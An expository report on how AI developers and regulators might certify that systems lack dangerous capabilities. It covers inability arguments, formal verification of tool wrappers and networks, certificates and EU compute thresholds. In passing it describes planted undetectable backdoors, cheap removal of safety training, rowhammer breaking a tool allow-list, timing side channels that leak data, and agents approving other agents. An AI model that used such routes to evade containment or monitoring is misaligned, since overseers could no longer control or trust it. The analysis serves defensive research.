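3. **Proxy tasks.** Testers cannot attack a real power station, so they use safe exercises that need similar skills, such as finding a hidden piece of text by breaking into a practice computer. They also need to know how real non-experts and apprentices do on the exercises, preferably by testing people. Without those scores, nobody can tell what the model's score means.
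4. **Elicitation.** Testers use good prompts, tools, scaffolding and fine-tuning until further effort brings little improvement. The more skilled the attacker in the claim, the harder they have to try. They record the process, and independent reviewers check it.
5. **A margin of safety.** The model should fall well short of the dangerous level, because somebody will probably find a better way of using it. Testers can estimate the distance by including easier versions of each task.
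6. **An expiry condition.** The argument covers a stated period and way of using the model. The developer specifies what would reopen it, such as new fine-tuning, a better scaffold or a new kind of attack, and how it would take the model offline in an emergency.

Suppose that apprentices solve 60% of the exercises, non-experts solve 10%, and non-experts with the model solve 15%. If the apprentices' score marks the dangerous level, the margin is 45 percentage points. Changing the scaffold has moved one model's score on other tasks by as much as 28 points. An improvement of that size would bring the non-experts with the model to 43%, using up most of the margin even without better fine-tuning. If they had started at 40%, the same improvement would have taken them to 68%, above the dangerous level.

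The expiry condition means little for open weights, since the developer cannot monitor or withdraw every copy. Goemans and colleagues say the argument for an open model may therefore need to cover a longer period. In practice, the developer would have to show that the model will stay below the dangerous level with the scaffolds and fine-tuning methods of several years from now.

### The weakest link

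Every part can fail, and Goemans and colleagues list many of the ways. Testers under commercial pressure may pick exercises the model does badly on. A government may have a private collection of software flaws to fine-tune the model on. Attackers who find a better scaffold have no reason to publish it. A new kind of attack may do its damage before anyone notices, and a company may hesitate to withdraw a profitable product.

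Elicitation is the weakest part of the argument, which depends on testers having tried hard enough that no realistic attacker could do much better. Testers can document everything they tried, but not what they failed to think of. Clymer and colleagues say that the assumptions behind elicitation by fine-tuning are not well understood. Goemans and colleagues divide elicitation failures into two kinds and assume, without giving evidence, that these are the only important ones. The same problem of completeness affects the list of attacks and the choice of evaluations, and they regard it as perhaps the central problem for AI safety cases.

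A large margin only partly makes up for this, because AI abilities are uneven. A model that cannot help with the easiest attack may still help with a harder one, and a model that fails the easier version of an exercise may still succeed at the real task. The margin is most convincing when a model is weak at every related task, as GPT-2 was.

If an argument depends on five claims, each with an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only 59%. Goemans and colleagues treat claims in their template as either true or false, and suggest that later versions should include probabilities. Doing so would at least stop a developer from presenting a chain of plausible assumptions as nearly certain.

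### When developers can no longer rule it out

Inability arguments work best for systems that are obviously too weak. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on them. It also predicted that systems would eventually cross dangerous thresholds and developers would then need to argue that nobody could use the systems' abilities to cause harm, a change that came quickly in biology.

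In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include stronger security for the weights and measures to stop the model from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled out that earlier models were capable enough to need these protections. It could not rule this out for Claude Opus 4, so it applied them without having established that the model needed them. OpenAI took a similar precaution in July with ChatGPT agent, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

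"Cannot rule out" describes the evidence more than the model. The model may be well above the threshold or slightly below it, and the tests may have become too easy to show which. Once a model answers nearly every proxy question correctly, the tester cannot use those questions to measure further capability. METR similarly could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Harder tests would help, but the most informative ones would involve making a real weapon.

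Anthropic later said in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI progress. It based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models, whereas the 2025 decision followed from tests that had become inconclusive. Acting on a forecast makes sense if safeguards take months to prepare and a new model could make an inability argument obsolete before reviewers have finished assessing it.

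Clymer and colleagues expected inability arguments to become harder to make as AI systems grow more capable, for a related reason. A system that could do half of all intellectual work, measured by economic value, would probably also have some dangerous abilities, such as earning money and copying itself online. This applies much less to narrow systems. A weather model can become far better at forecasting without getting any better at hacking, so an argument that it cannot hack may remain sound while its design stays the same. AlphaFold's successors could likewise improve without learning to write software, though their developers might no longer be able to rule out harmful uses within biology.

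### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research tries to explain what a model is doing by studying its internal activity. In principle, it could help where testing is weakest. If researchers could identify everything a model knows about pathogens, they would not need to guess which prompts might reveal that knowledge.

Current methods are much better at detecting a capability than at establishing its absence. Suppose a model answers biology questions no better than chance, but a researcher can read the correct answers from its internal activity. The model evidently still has the knowledge, and the developer should reject the inability argument. If the researcher finds nothing, the result is inconclusive, as it is when a prompt fails, because the knowledge may be absent or stored in a form that the method does not detect.

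Clymer and colleagues wrote in 2024 that interpretability was not fine-grained enough to support a conservative argument that a system is safe. In the think-tank report *We have no science of safe AI*, Janků, Reddel and colleagues also conclude that neither interpretability nor capability tests can give strong assurance about advanced AI. Interpretability faces two further obstacles to certifying that a capability is absent. Skills in a trained network often share neurons, so there may be no separate "hacking part" to look for. A network can also contain no information about a set of answers and still be able to learn them in one training step, so even a perfect inventory of its present knowledge would not reveal how easily somebody could extend it.

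Testers can already use access to a model's internals to make tests harder. Two of Che and colleagues' attacks altered the numbers a model computes as it runs, leaving its weights unchanged, and their success tended to correlate with that of prompt attacks. Adding results from modified models to those from prompts also improved predictions of how well the strongest prompt attack would work, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83 in one comparison. For now, a certifier can learn more by using internal access to try to make the model succeed than by inspecting the model and finding nothing.

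## What can be proved

Testers can try only some of the inputs a system might receive, but a mathematical proof can cover all of them. For this reason, the Future of Life Institute would require formal proofs for systems that are highly capable, autonomous and general. A proof applies to a mathematical description, though, so its value depends on whether the description matches the real system and captures what people want from it.

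### The parts of a formal guarantee

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, use the term "guaranteed safe" for AI systems whose safety rests on three components:

- The specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. Engineers can write one by hand, or a predictor such as Scientist AI might learn one from data.
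- The verifier establishes that the system meets the specification if the world model is correct. It produces a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure.

Suppose a program recommends drug doses. A verifier can prove from the program alone that it never recommends more than 50 mg. To prove that its advice never harms a patient, the verifier would also need a mathematical description of the patient's body.

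Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10. They put ad hoc testing at level 1 and think strong guarantees need level 8 or above. At level 8, the verifier can at least calculate how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not yet covered.

### A proof about a list of tools

A small example has all three components. A company runs an agent that may use only a web search and a calculator. A wrapper, which is a short program between the model and its tools, handles each step as follows:

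1. It reads the name of the tool that the model has requested.
2. If the name is on the approved list, it calls that tool.
3. Otherwise, it calls nothing and returns an error.

The specification is that the system never calls a tool outside the list. If *A* is the list and *c*ₜ is the tool called at step *t*, then:

for every step *t*, *c*ₜ ∈ *A* or *c*ₜ = none

The world model consists of three assumptions: the AI system can reach tools only through the wrapper, nobody changes the list during the run, and the computer executes the wrapper as written.

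Before the first step, the system has called no tools, so the claim holds. If it holds after some step, it also holds after the next one, because the wrapper either calls a tool from the list or calls nothing. It therefore holds after any number of steps. The verifier here is a proof checker, a program such as Lean that confirms each line of the reasoning.

The proof uses no facts about the model, so it would still hold if the company replaced the model with a far more capable or even hostile one. But the proof is only as useful as the list of approved tools. If the company approves a tool that runs any code it receives, the agent could delete files through that tool even though the proof is correct.

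### What Rice's theorem rules out

People who think such proofs must fail for AI usually cite Rice's theorem, from 1953. The theorem is that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

For example, suppose somebody had a checker that could always tell whether a program would ever make a payment. They could take any program that makes no payments and add a line at the end that makes one. The new program pays if and only if the original finishes, so the checker could decide whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

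In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider uses incomputability and other limits to argue that complete control of advanced AI is unattainable. Haider's definition of complete control includes full predictability of the AI's actions. A certifier needs much less than that, since the wrapper proof works without predicting any requests.

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that succeeds on every program. It still allows a checker that sometimes answers "unknown", and engineers can write programs simple enough to get a definite answer. The theorem also doesn't apply to a network of fixed size with a finite set of inputs, because one could in principle test every input. In practice there are too many, since even a small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has about 10^1,888 possible versions. An agent with unlimited memory and time is closer to an arbitrary program, but limiting both makes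 the problem finite again.

### Proofs about neural networks

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write the problem of verifying a network as:

for every *x* in *X*, ψ(*f*(*x*))

Here *X* is a set of inputs, *f* is the network and ψ is the property its output should have. The most common property is robustness, meaning that a classifier gives an image the same label after any small change to its pixels.

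Most verifiers calculate a lower and an upper limit for each number in the network, layer by layer. Suppose two inputs each lie between −1 and 1. One neuron adds them and another subtracts the second from the first, so both results lie between −2 and 2. If the next layer adds those results, the simplest method gives a range from −4 to 4. The true range is −2 to 2, because the second input cancels out. If only outputs above 3 are unsafe, this network is safe, but the simplest method cannot prove it.

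Better methods track how the numbers depend on one another. If the limits are still too loose, the verifier splits the problem into cases, such as a neuron being on or off, and checks each one. Each split can double the number of cases. Memory also runs out, so Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided the calculation between two chips. One way of dividing it halved the peak memory but made the limits much looser in deeper networks.

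An annual competition provides the best evidence of what verifiers can handle. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give these results for the winning tool, α,β-CROWN:

| Networks | Weights in each | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | About 4,000 | Same class when someone rewords a sentence | 418 proved and 662 disproved, out of 1,080 |
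| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Turn advice follows set rules | 139 proved and 47 disproved, out of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label after tiny changes to the pixels | 123 proved out of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label after changes to one or more pixels | 18 proved out of 18 |

VGG16's 138 million weights make verification look more advanced than it is. Each of the 18 proofs covers only small changes to one image. The transformers, which share their basic design with language models, were about 2,000 times smaller than VGG16, and the winning tool still failed on more than a third of the cases. Kimi K3.1 Pro has roughly 20,000 times as many weights as VGG16. In the sentence test, a language model first turned each sentence into numbers, and the verifiers checked only the tiny classifier that received those numbers.

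Verifiers can also be wrong. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases. The test's designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, so a tool that returned "proved" every time would have received full marks. ACT received ten penalties elsewhere for wrong or unsupported answers, and one of the leading tools received 94. In the long term, the organisers want every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

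*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) describes rigorous reasoning about general-purpose transformers as an open question. *BEAVER* (2025) made progress on the smaller problem of bounding the probability that a language model's response to one given prompt has some property. It explores possible responses and adds up their probabilities. If the acceptable responses found so far account for 90% and the unacceptable ones for 2%, the true chance of an unacceptable response is between 2% and 10%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) also calculates formal limits on the probability of harmful outputs. A certifier would need such a limit for every prompt an attacker might choose, and there are too many to check one at a time.

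### Behaviour that no feasible test can find

A supplier could also hide behaviour on purpose. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The program passes every accuracy test, but the company has kept a secret key that lets anyone who has it find a slight change to an application that will get it approved.

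Goldwasser and colleagues prove that someone can add such a mechanism to any classifier using digital signatures, which computers use to confirm who sent a message. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. For two simple training methods, they prove that even an inspector with all the weights and training data cannot efficiently tell an altered classifier from an unaltered one. Both results assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient program to solve, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

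The stronger result also limits what can be proved about robustness. For every input to an altered classifier, some slight change flips the answer, so no sound verifier will certify the classifier as robust. If an efficient, sound verifier could certify even a modest share of the honest classifiers, inspectors could use it to tell them from altered ones, which the theorem rules out. For those training methods, such a verifier must therefore fail to certify almost all the honest classifiers too. The competition's proofs do not contradict this, because they involve particular finite networks, some of them trained to be easy to verify.

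Fine-tuning recovered most of the password-locked abilities in experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a signature-based mechanism can survive further training. Their proof covers classifiers that give simple answers, and hiding a complete skill, such as hacking, inside a language model remains a large step beyond that.

The suggested defences do not require finding the mechanism. The bank could add random noise to each application, which might disrupt the secret change, but only if the bank knows roughly how large that change is. The bank could also demand proof that the company ran the training honestly, with random numbers that the company did not choose.

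### Properties without an agreed definition

A neural network follows precise instructions, so people can in principle verify it. But as *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out, they must first define correctness mathematically. To prove that a system lacks generality, somebody might start with this:

for every task *d* outside the scope, and every training method that costs less than *C*, score(*d*) < *s*

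This covers both what the system can do and what it could quickly learn. However, nobody has a complete list of tasks, and the relevant training methods include some that haven't been invented yet. A verifier could use fixed lists of tasks and training methods, but the guarantee would then depend on who wrote the lists.

"Cannot plan" is just as hard to define. A chess program that searches through future moves could give the same answers as an enormous table with one stored move for each position, yet only the program plans. A definition based on outputs therefore cannot separate them. A definition based on structure can miss planning, because an inspector may prove that the code around a neural network contains no search procedure while the network does something equivalent in its layers.

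Researchers have exact formulas for narrower ideas, including how well a goal predicts a system's choices and how much information its weights contain about an answer. Someone has to specify the goal or the answer before these formulas can be used.

Dalrymple and colleagues find a similar problem with harm. Whether a chatbot's advice will hurt someone depends on countless facts about that person's life. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes is harmful, but they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. They could also measure something easier, such as the number of complaints, but a capable system might reduce complaints without reducing harm.

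### Proofs about the container

People can state much more exact claims about the software around a model:

| Part of the container | Claim that someone could prove | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The system never calls a tool outside the list | Harm done with approved tools |
| Output channel | Every output is one of ten labels | Wrong labels, and people who rely on them |
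| Shutdown | After a stop command, the system starts no new tool calls | Effects of earlier calls, and copies running elsewhere |

A restricted output channel also limits how much information can leave. If a hospital's X-ray reader returns one of ten labels, each answer carries at most log₂ 10 (about 3.3) bits, however broad the model is. A thousand answers carry at most 415 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph. The model could send more by varying how long it takes to answer, so the software should release answers at fixed times.

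Dalrymple and colleagues recommend specifying safety for a whole system when its parts are too hard to define. For example, engineers can define a collision exactly, although nobody can do the same for a network's correct recognition of a pedestrian.

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) applies the idea to the calculations that follow a language model's output. Suppose a model extracts prices from a contract and ordinary software adds them up. A certificate checked in Lean could guarantee that the sum is correct, but not that the model read the prices correctly.

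Proofs of this kind support the claim that a hosted system has no permission to do something, but they are no evidence that the model lacks the ability or disposition to do it.

### What a proof takes for granted

The wrapper proof assumes that memory changes only when a program writes to it. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, describes an attack called rowhammer that breaks this assumption. A program rapidly changes the memory cells on either side of a protected cell. This disturbs the protected cell electrically and can change its contents, although the circuit diagram makes that look impossible. If the cell held part of the approved list, an agent might gain a new tool without the wrapper breaking its rules.

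Attackers have already defeated some formally verified systems through their hardware, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge. They want proofs that start from the physics of each chip and sensor, and devices that erase their secret keys if someone tampers with them. A buyer would still have to trust that the factory built the chip as designed. A proof about the software alone would still help, because an attacker who could otherwise have used an ordinary software bug would need a flaw in the hardware.

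Rounding causes a smaller gap. Many verifiers treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. Ladner and colleagues warn that results very close to a limit can therefore change from one machine to another.

The remaining assumptions are about what people do. They have to install the same wrapper that the verifier checked, close every other connection, and not add tools, even under deadline pressure. In Anthropic's hacking exercises, the written instructions said that the models had no internet access, but they did, so even a valid proof based on those instructions would have relied on a false assumption.

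Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for such errors. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps, a property proved within it holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, the guaranteed probability is only about 37% over 1,000 steps.

### Verified code in place of networks

Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed a more radical solution in 2023. If networks are too hard to verify, developers could use AI to produce ordinary programs that do the same work. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include both men, describe two ways to produce such a program along with a proof. An AI system could write the program directly, or researchers could use interpretability tools to extract the method a network has learned and turn it into code.

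The main attraction of a verified program is that nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it or its proof. Finding a proof may take great intelligence, but a few hundred lines of human-written code can check one. A verified program might also be so narrow that, like a chess program with hand-written rules, it could not learn a new subject from a little fine-tuning.

Tegmark and Omohundro would also build verified hardware, including AI chips that work only in approved places or have a remote off-switch. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes a large government programme to develop such proofs. He says they are already possible for short programs and simple properties, and hopes AI will extend them to wrappers and eventually to AI itself.

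Critics doubt that the method can address the most important risks. One of Tegmark and Omohundro's examples is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That may be feasible if the specification is a fixed list of forbidden sequences. But proving that the machine can never make anything dangerous would require a model of how any new sequence affects the human body. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* calls the science needed for such proposals wildly beyond the state of the art, because researchers do not know what much of our genetic material does.

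Engineering experience supports the critics. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal methods to check part of the computer system that guided the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars in 2021. The engineers could rule out certain faults in the design's logic, but not a broken component or an unexpected gust of wind.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Making the assumptions explicit is useful, but it doesn't make them true. They also argue that if AI can plan reliably enough to threaten humanity, people should be able to build models accurate enough to prevent it. That is less convincing, because the model has to cover every plan that might work and an attacker needs only one.

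*Formal Verification is Overrated* raises the other objection. It supports using AI to write verified software, but argues that doing this instead of building generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. Nobody has yet turned anything like a modern language model into readable code, so a company that used only verified programs would have to stop offering most of what its customers now use AI for. The programme looks much stronger for wrappers, operating systems and access controls, which are already ordinary code.

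### What AI-written proofs change

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues noted that even fairly simple proofs about software took a lot of highly specialised work. That is changing quickly. During 2026, AI systems produced machine-checked proofs of results that mathematicians had sought for decades, and they can apply the same skill to software. Claude Code largely built vibecheck, the runner-up in the verification competition, over two months. Vibecheck settled 3,108 of the 3,373 cases in the main track without a recorded error, although it did not come with a proof of its own correctness.

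Dalrymple and colleagues hoped to automate proof with a narrow system, trained only on mathematics and computer science and able to act only by sending proofs to a checker. General models such as Claude can now do much of this work. The checker still protects users from the models' mistakes, but the models must also be contained.

Researchers are also making it easier to connect proofs to networks. *TorchLean* (2026) lets people define, run and verify a neural network inside Lean, which reduces the risk that the network in the proof differs from the one in use. In *Spec2Weights* (2026), a language model writes the weights of a small network to follow a specification, and a certificate identifies the inputs on which the network follows it exactly. On other inputs, the network can fail without warning. The certificate also doesn't check whether the specification is correct, so a specification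 with last year's tax rates will produce a certified network that calculates the wrong tax.

Making proofs easier to produce helps least with this kind of mistake. Experts agreed on precise statements of the famous problems in mathematics long before anyone solved them, but there is no such statement for "this model cannot plan". Even the wrapper's specification is incomplete, because a wrapper that never calls any tool would satisfy it.

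Engineers can look for such gaps by checking whether a useless or deliberately faulty program still passes. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest having AI criticise a draft specification or find cases where two drafts give different answers. A person who knows the job then has to decide which answer is right.

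## Certificates, audits and legal thresholds

A hospital that wants to buy an AI system cannot run thousands of trials on it or check a proof about its software, so it has to rely on someone who has done so. A certificate would be a natural way to pass on that assurance, but governments have mostly used simpler tools: legal thresholds based on the computing power used to train a system, and inspections of how companies manage risk.

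### What a certificate would have to state

The claim that a system "is not autonomous" is too vague to certify. A certifier would have to state which property is absent, to what degree, in exactly which system and setting, after which changes, and for how long. The table gives these details for two invented products: an agent that handles invoices on its developer's own servers, and a general model whose weights anyone can download.

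| Term | Hosted invoice agent | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Making payments without a person | Helping novices with biological weapons |
| Limit | No payment without an employee's approval | On agreed tests, novices with the model score at most 5 points more than novices with only the internet |
| Exact system | Listed versions of the model, prompts, tools and approval software | One file of weights |
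| Setting | One company's accounts, with no other connections | Any computer, scaffold or search tool |
| Permitted modifications | New wording in the prompts, but no new tools | Any fine-tuning that costs up to $50,000 |
| Expiry | After a year, or when anything else changes | After a year, although people will go on using their copies |

The first certificate can exclude most modifications because the developer can prevent them, but the second has to cover whatever strangers are likely to do. The second could also become false without any change to the file, if somebody found a way to restore the missing knowledge for $5,000. The certifier would then need to withdraw the certificate and tell everyone who relied on it.

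### The autonomy certificate

Feng and colleagues, who divide agents into five levels according to the role left to the user, propose a certificate for autonomy. It is a digital document that sets the highest level at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of prompts, set of tools and environment. The procedure has five steps:

1. The developer gives the certifier a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is like a safety case but argues that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher.
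2. The certifier checks the argument with private tests of its own.
3. If the agent passes, the certifier issues a certificate for that level. Otherwise, the developer can revise the agent or the argument and try again.
4. The certificate goes into the agent's metadata, where other developers and other agents can read it.
5. If the agent's specifications or environment change, the developer has to renew the certificate. Minor updates could get a faster review.

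A new tool that can alter a database creates situations in which the agent should ask for approval, and the original tests could not have covered them. The certifier could be a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company. Feng and colleagues compare a private certifier to Cloudflare, which issues security certificates to websites. The comparison is limited because a browser can check a website's certificate with a quick calculation on every visit, but no such calculation can confirm that an agent still behaves as it did in the tests.

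The proposal covers the property, the limit, the system and the setting. It sets no fixed expiry date for certificates, so one could stay valid for years while attackers found new ways to manipulate the agent.

A larger gap is that the user can be another AI agent, because the term covers whoever makes the initial request. An agent certified at level 4, where the user is an approver, could therefore get all its approvals from a second agent, and its certificate would still be accurate. A certificate meant to keep people in control has to specify a human approver.

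### When somebody changes a copy

Suppose the invoice agent passes at level 4 and its developer later publishes the model's weights. Someone downloads them, writes a short agent loop with no approval step and connects it to a bank account. The certificate still accurately describes the original agent, but it offers no protection against the new one. It could also mislead people if someone copied it into the new agent's metadata.

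A digital signature would help people check whether a system has changed since it was certified. The certifier could calculate a short code, called a hash, from the weights, prompts and tool list, and then sign it. Anyone with those files could repeat the calculation to see whether anything had changed. But correcting a spelling mistake would change the hash just as a serious alteration would, and the hash would protect only people who checked it.

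Toh and Jain argue, because of cases like this, that an evaluation of a model does not carry over to its derivatives. People can also merge a published model with others or compress it, then publish the result for others to modify again. With each generation, the systems in use can differ more from the tested model. As evidence, Toh and Jain cite 2023 studies in which researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2 models, in one case with less than $200 of computing.

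Those studies are good evidence that a certificate based on refusals does not carry over to modified copies of a model, but weaker evidence about a certificate based on inability. If a certifier spent $50,000 on several kinds of fine-tuning and the model still could not do the dangerous task, that would be some evidence that copies modified for less money could not do it either. An evaluation can therefore cover modified copies to the extent that the evaluator tried similar modifications.

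Toh and Jain would make access to a system depend partly on whether its safeguards survive hostile fine-tuning. The developer would have to show that they do, and until then the system could be placed provisionally in a more restricted tier. The decision has to come before the weights are public.

### Cars, aircraft and reactors

The vehicle standard SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, also defines an operational design domain as the conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. A robotaxi might be designed to drive itself on mapped city streets in dry weather but not in snow. An AI certificate could describe the conditions it covers in the same way. However, J3016 provides definitions, not a safety test, and the manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the system to do.

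A car can check many of these conditions with maps and sensors, and a highly automated one is supposed to stop safely if it can't continue. A general language model would have much more trouble detecting that it has left its intended domain, because a user can move from bookkeeping to hacking in one sentence and may disguise the change.

Aviation regulators also set numerical targets. For large passenger aircraft, a failure that would cause a crash should typically have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers establish this by measuring how often individual parts fail and calculating the combined probability, rather than by flying an aircraft for a billion hours. If a pump fails once in 100,000 hours, and its backup fails independently at the same rate, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours.

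That method does not work for software, which does not wear out like a pump. Aviation's main software standard, DO-178C, instead specifies how developers must work. Developers need more reviews, tests and traceable requirements when a fault could have worse consequences. Requiring a numerical guarantee about a neural network would therefore be stricter than what aviation usually requires for ordinary code.

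Nuclear power has numerical targets too. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's usual benchmark for reactor core damage is a one-in-10,000 chance per year, which is less strict than the one-in-a-million meltdown risk that the Future of Life Institute cites. Engineers estimate either risk by working through chains of events, such as a broken pipe followed by a failed pump.

Reactor operators can do this because they understand the physics of a reactor, have records of how its parts fail, and cannot make major changes without the regulator's approval. A general AI model has no list of parts with known failure rates, and anyone can alter an open-weight model. Attackers also search for general models' rare failures. A narrow system on its developer's own servers is most like a reactor, because the developer can keep it unchanged and record its failures.

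### Computing power as a legal stand-in

Regulators would like a test that companies can apply before they train a model. The amount of computing is convenient because developers have to plan it in advance. For large language models, a common estimate is:

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

Training a model takes about *C* = 6*ND* arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. Processing a token takes about two operations per weight, and calculating how to adjust the weights takes about four more. For a model with 7 billion weights trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, *C* is 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2.4 × 10¹²), or about 10²³.

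The EU uses the same figure to identify general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies the AI Act, though only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

| Training computing | Consequence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10²³ operations | A model that generates language, or turns text into images or video, normally counts as general-purpose | Commission guideline |
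| More than 10²⁵ operations | The law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and its developer has extra safety duties | EU law |
| More than a third of the original model's training | Whoever modified the model becomes legally responsible for the modified version | Commission guideline |
| More than 10²⁷ operations | Nobody may train or deploy the model until an international agreement lifts the cap | Future of Life Institute proposal |

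The Commission decided that it could not list every ability that makes a model general, and it calls computing an "imperfect proxy". It added the condition about language because models can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that the draft threshold was a tenth of the final one. The Commission raised it after deciding that some of the models behind the draft figure were unrepresentative, because academics and nonprofits had trained them only for research.

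The Commission's examples show that the computing used in training is only loosely related to a model's size. Training a model with 600 million weights on 36 trillion tokens takes 1.3 × 10²³ operations, which is above the threshold, while training one with 3.8 billion weights on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10²², which is below it. Developers' estimates only have to be accurate to within 30%, so two honest developers could put the 7-billion-weight model on different sides of the threshold.

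The amount of computing used in training is an even worse guide to breadth, so the Commission allows exceptions. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations is not general-purpose if it can do only one narrow task, such as transcribing speech, playing chess or modelling the weather. A sound-effects generator that also produces speech is exempt if the speech is incoherent and the model can do little else. A model below the threshold can still count as general-purpose if it is competent at a wide range of tasks.

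### Why the thresholds weaken

Better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability. If the amount halved every year, an ability that takes 4 × 10²⁵ operations today would take 5 × 10²⁴ in three years, and a model that had it could fall below the EU's 10²⁵ threshold. Toh and Jain conclude that the amount of computing should set a minimum for how strictly regulators treat a system, not a maximum. A large amount can justify closer attention, but a small amount is not proof that a model is safe.

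Distillation creates another gap, because the Commission does not require developers to count the computing used to train the larger model. A student model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations could therefore stay below the threshold even if its teacher model took 10²⁶. Developers do have to count the computing they use to generate private synthetic data, including for examples they later discard.

Extra computation at run time can also make up for less training. Davidson and colleagues estimate that, on a favourable test, an agent that gives subtasks to copies of itself gains as much as it would from more than ten times the training compute. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ operations might therefore perform some tasks as well as one trained with 2 × 10²⁵, but its legal status would stay the same.

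The Future of Life Institute would also cap the computation used to run a model at 10²⁰ operations per second. A language model with 100 billion weights needs roughly 2 × 10¹¹ operations to produce a token, so the cap would allow about 500 million tokens per second. This would restrict enormous services, but a smaller group of agents could still work on one dangerous problem for months, because the cap limits the speed of computation and not the total.

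Fixed thresholds can also become too broad. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass 10²⁵, a threshold based on 2023 technology. Raising it would exempt models that are no longer near the frontier, but also more of the efficient new ones, so no single number solves both problems. CERRE (2025), a policy research centre, similarly criticises the AI Act's reliance on one-dimensional thresholds.

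The 10²⁵ threshold is still in force after the July 2026 amendments, as a marked-up copy of the law from the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) shows. The law requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary and lets it add benchmarks and other indicators. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. A study for the Commission by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, recommends reviewing the threshold regularly.

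### The one-third rule

Under the Commission's guidelines, people who fine-tune or otherwise modify a model take on its developer's duties only if they significantly change its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The usual sign is that the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. If they cannot find out or estimate that amount, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. Those who do take on the duties need to document only the modification.

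This threshold is far above what it takes to restore a missing capability. Training on ten harmless examples undid most of one model's unlearning. Even the much longer attack on the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models used only 305 million tokens. A third of their original training would be about 183 billion tokens, or 600 times as much. Scaffolding requires no training, so using it to turn a chatbot into an agent would never meet the one-third threshold.

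The European Commission reasonably expects a modification of this size to change a model significantly, but smaller modifications may do so too. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold and calls the rule mainly forward-looking.

The rule makes more sense as a way of dividing up legal work, because without it thousands of small companies might have to document models they had barely changed. The original developer of a model with systemic risk still has to assess and reduce its risks for as long as the model exists. But if the weights are public, the developer cannot repair or withdraw copies held by other people, and those people may have no similar duty to assess and reduce the risks.

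### Who audits, and what they can see

The EU now has the strongest inspection powers described here. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 staff. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can also restrict a model's availability and fine its developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

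An inspector with access only to the model could not determine what a complete agent can do. The July amendments help when the same company makes the model and the agent. In that case, the AI Office is solely responsible for overseeing both, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) explains. This arrangement does not cover a company that builds an agent on another company's model.

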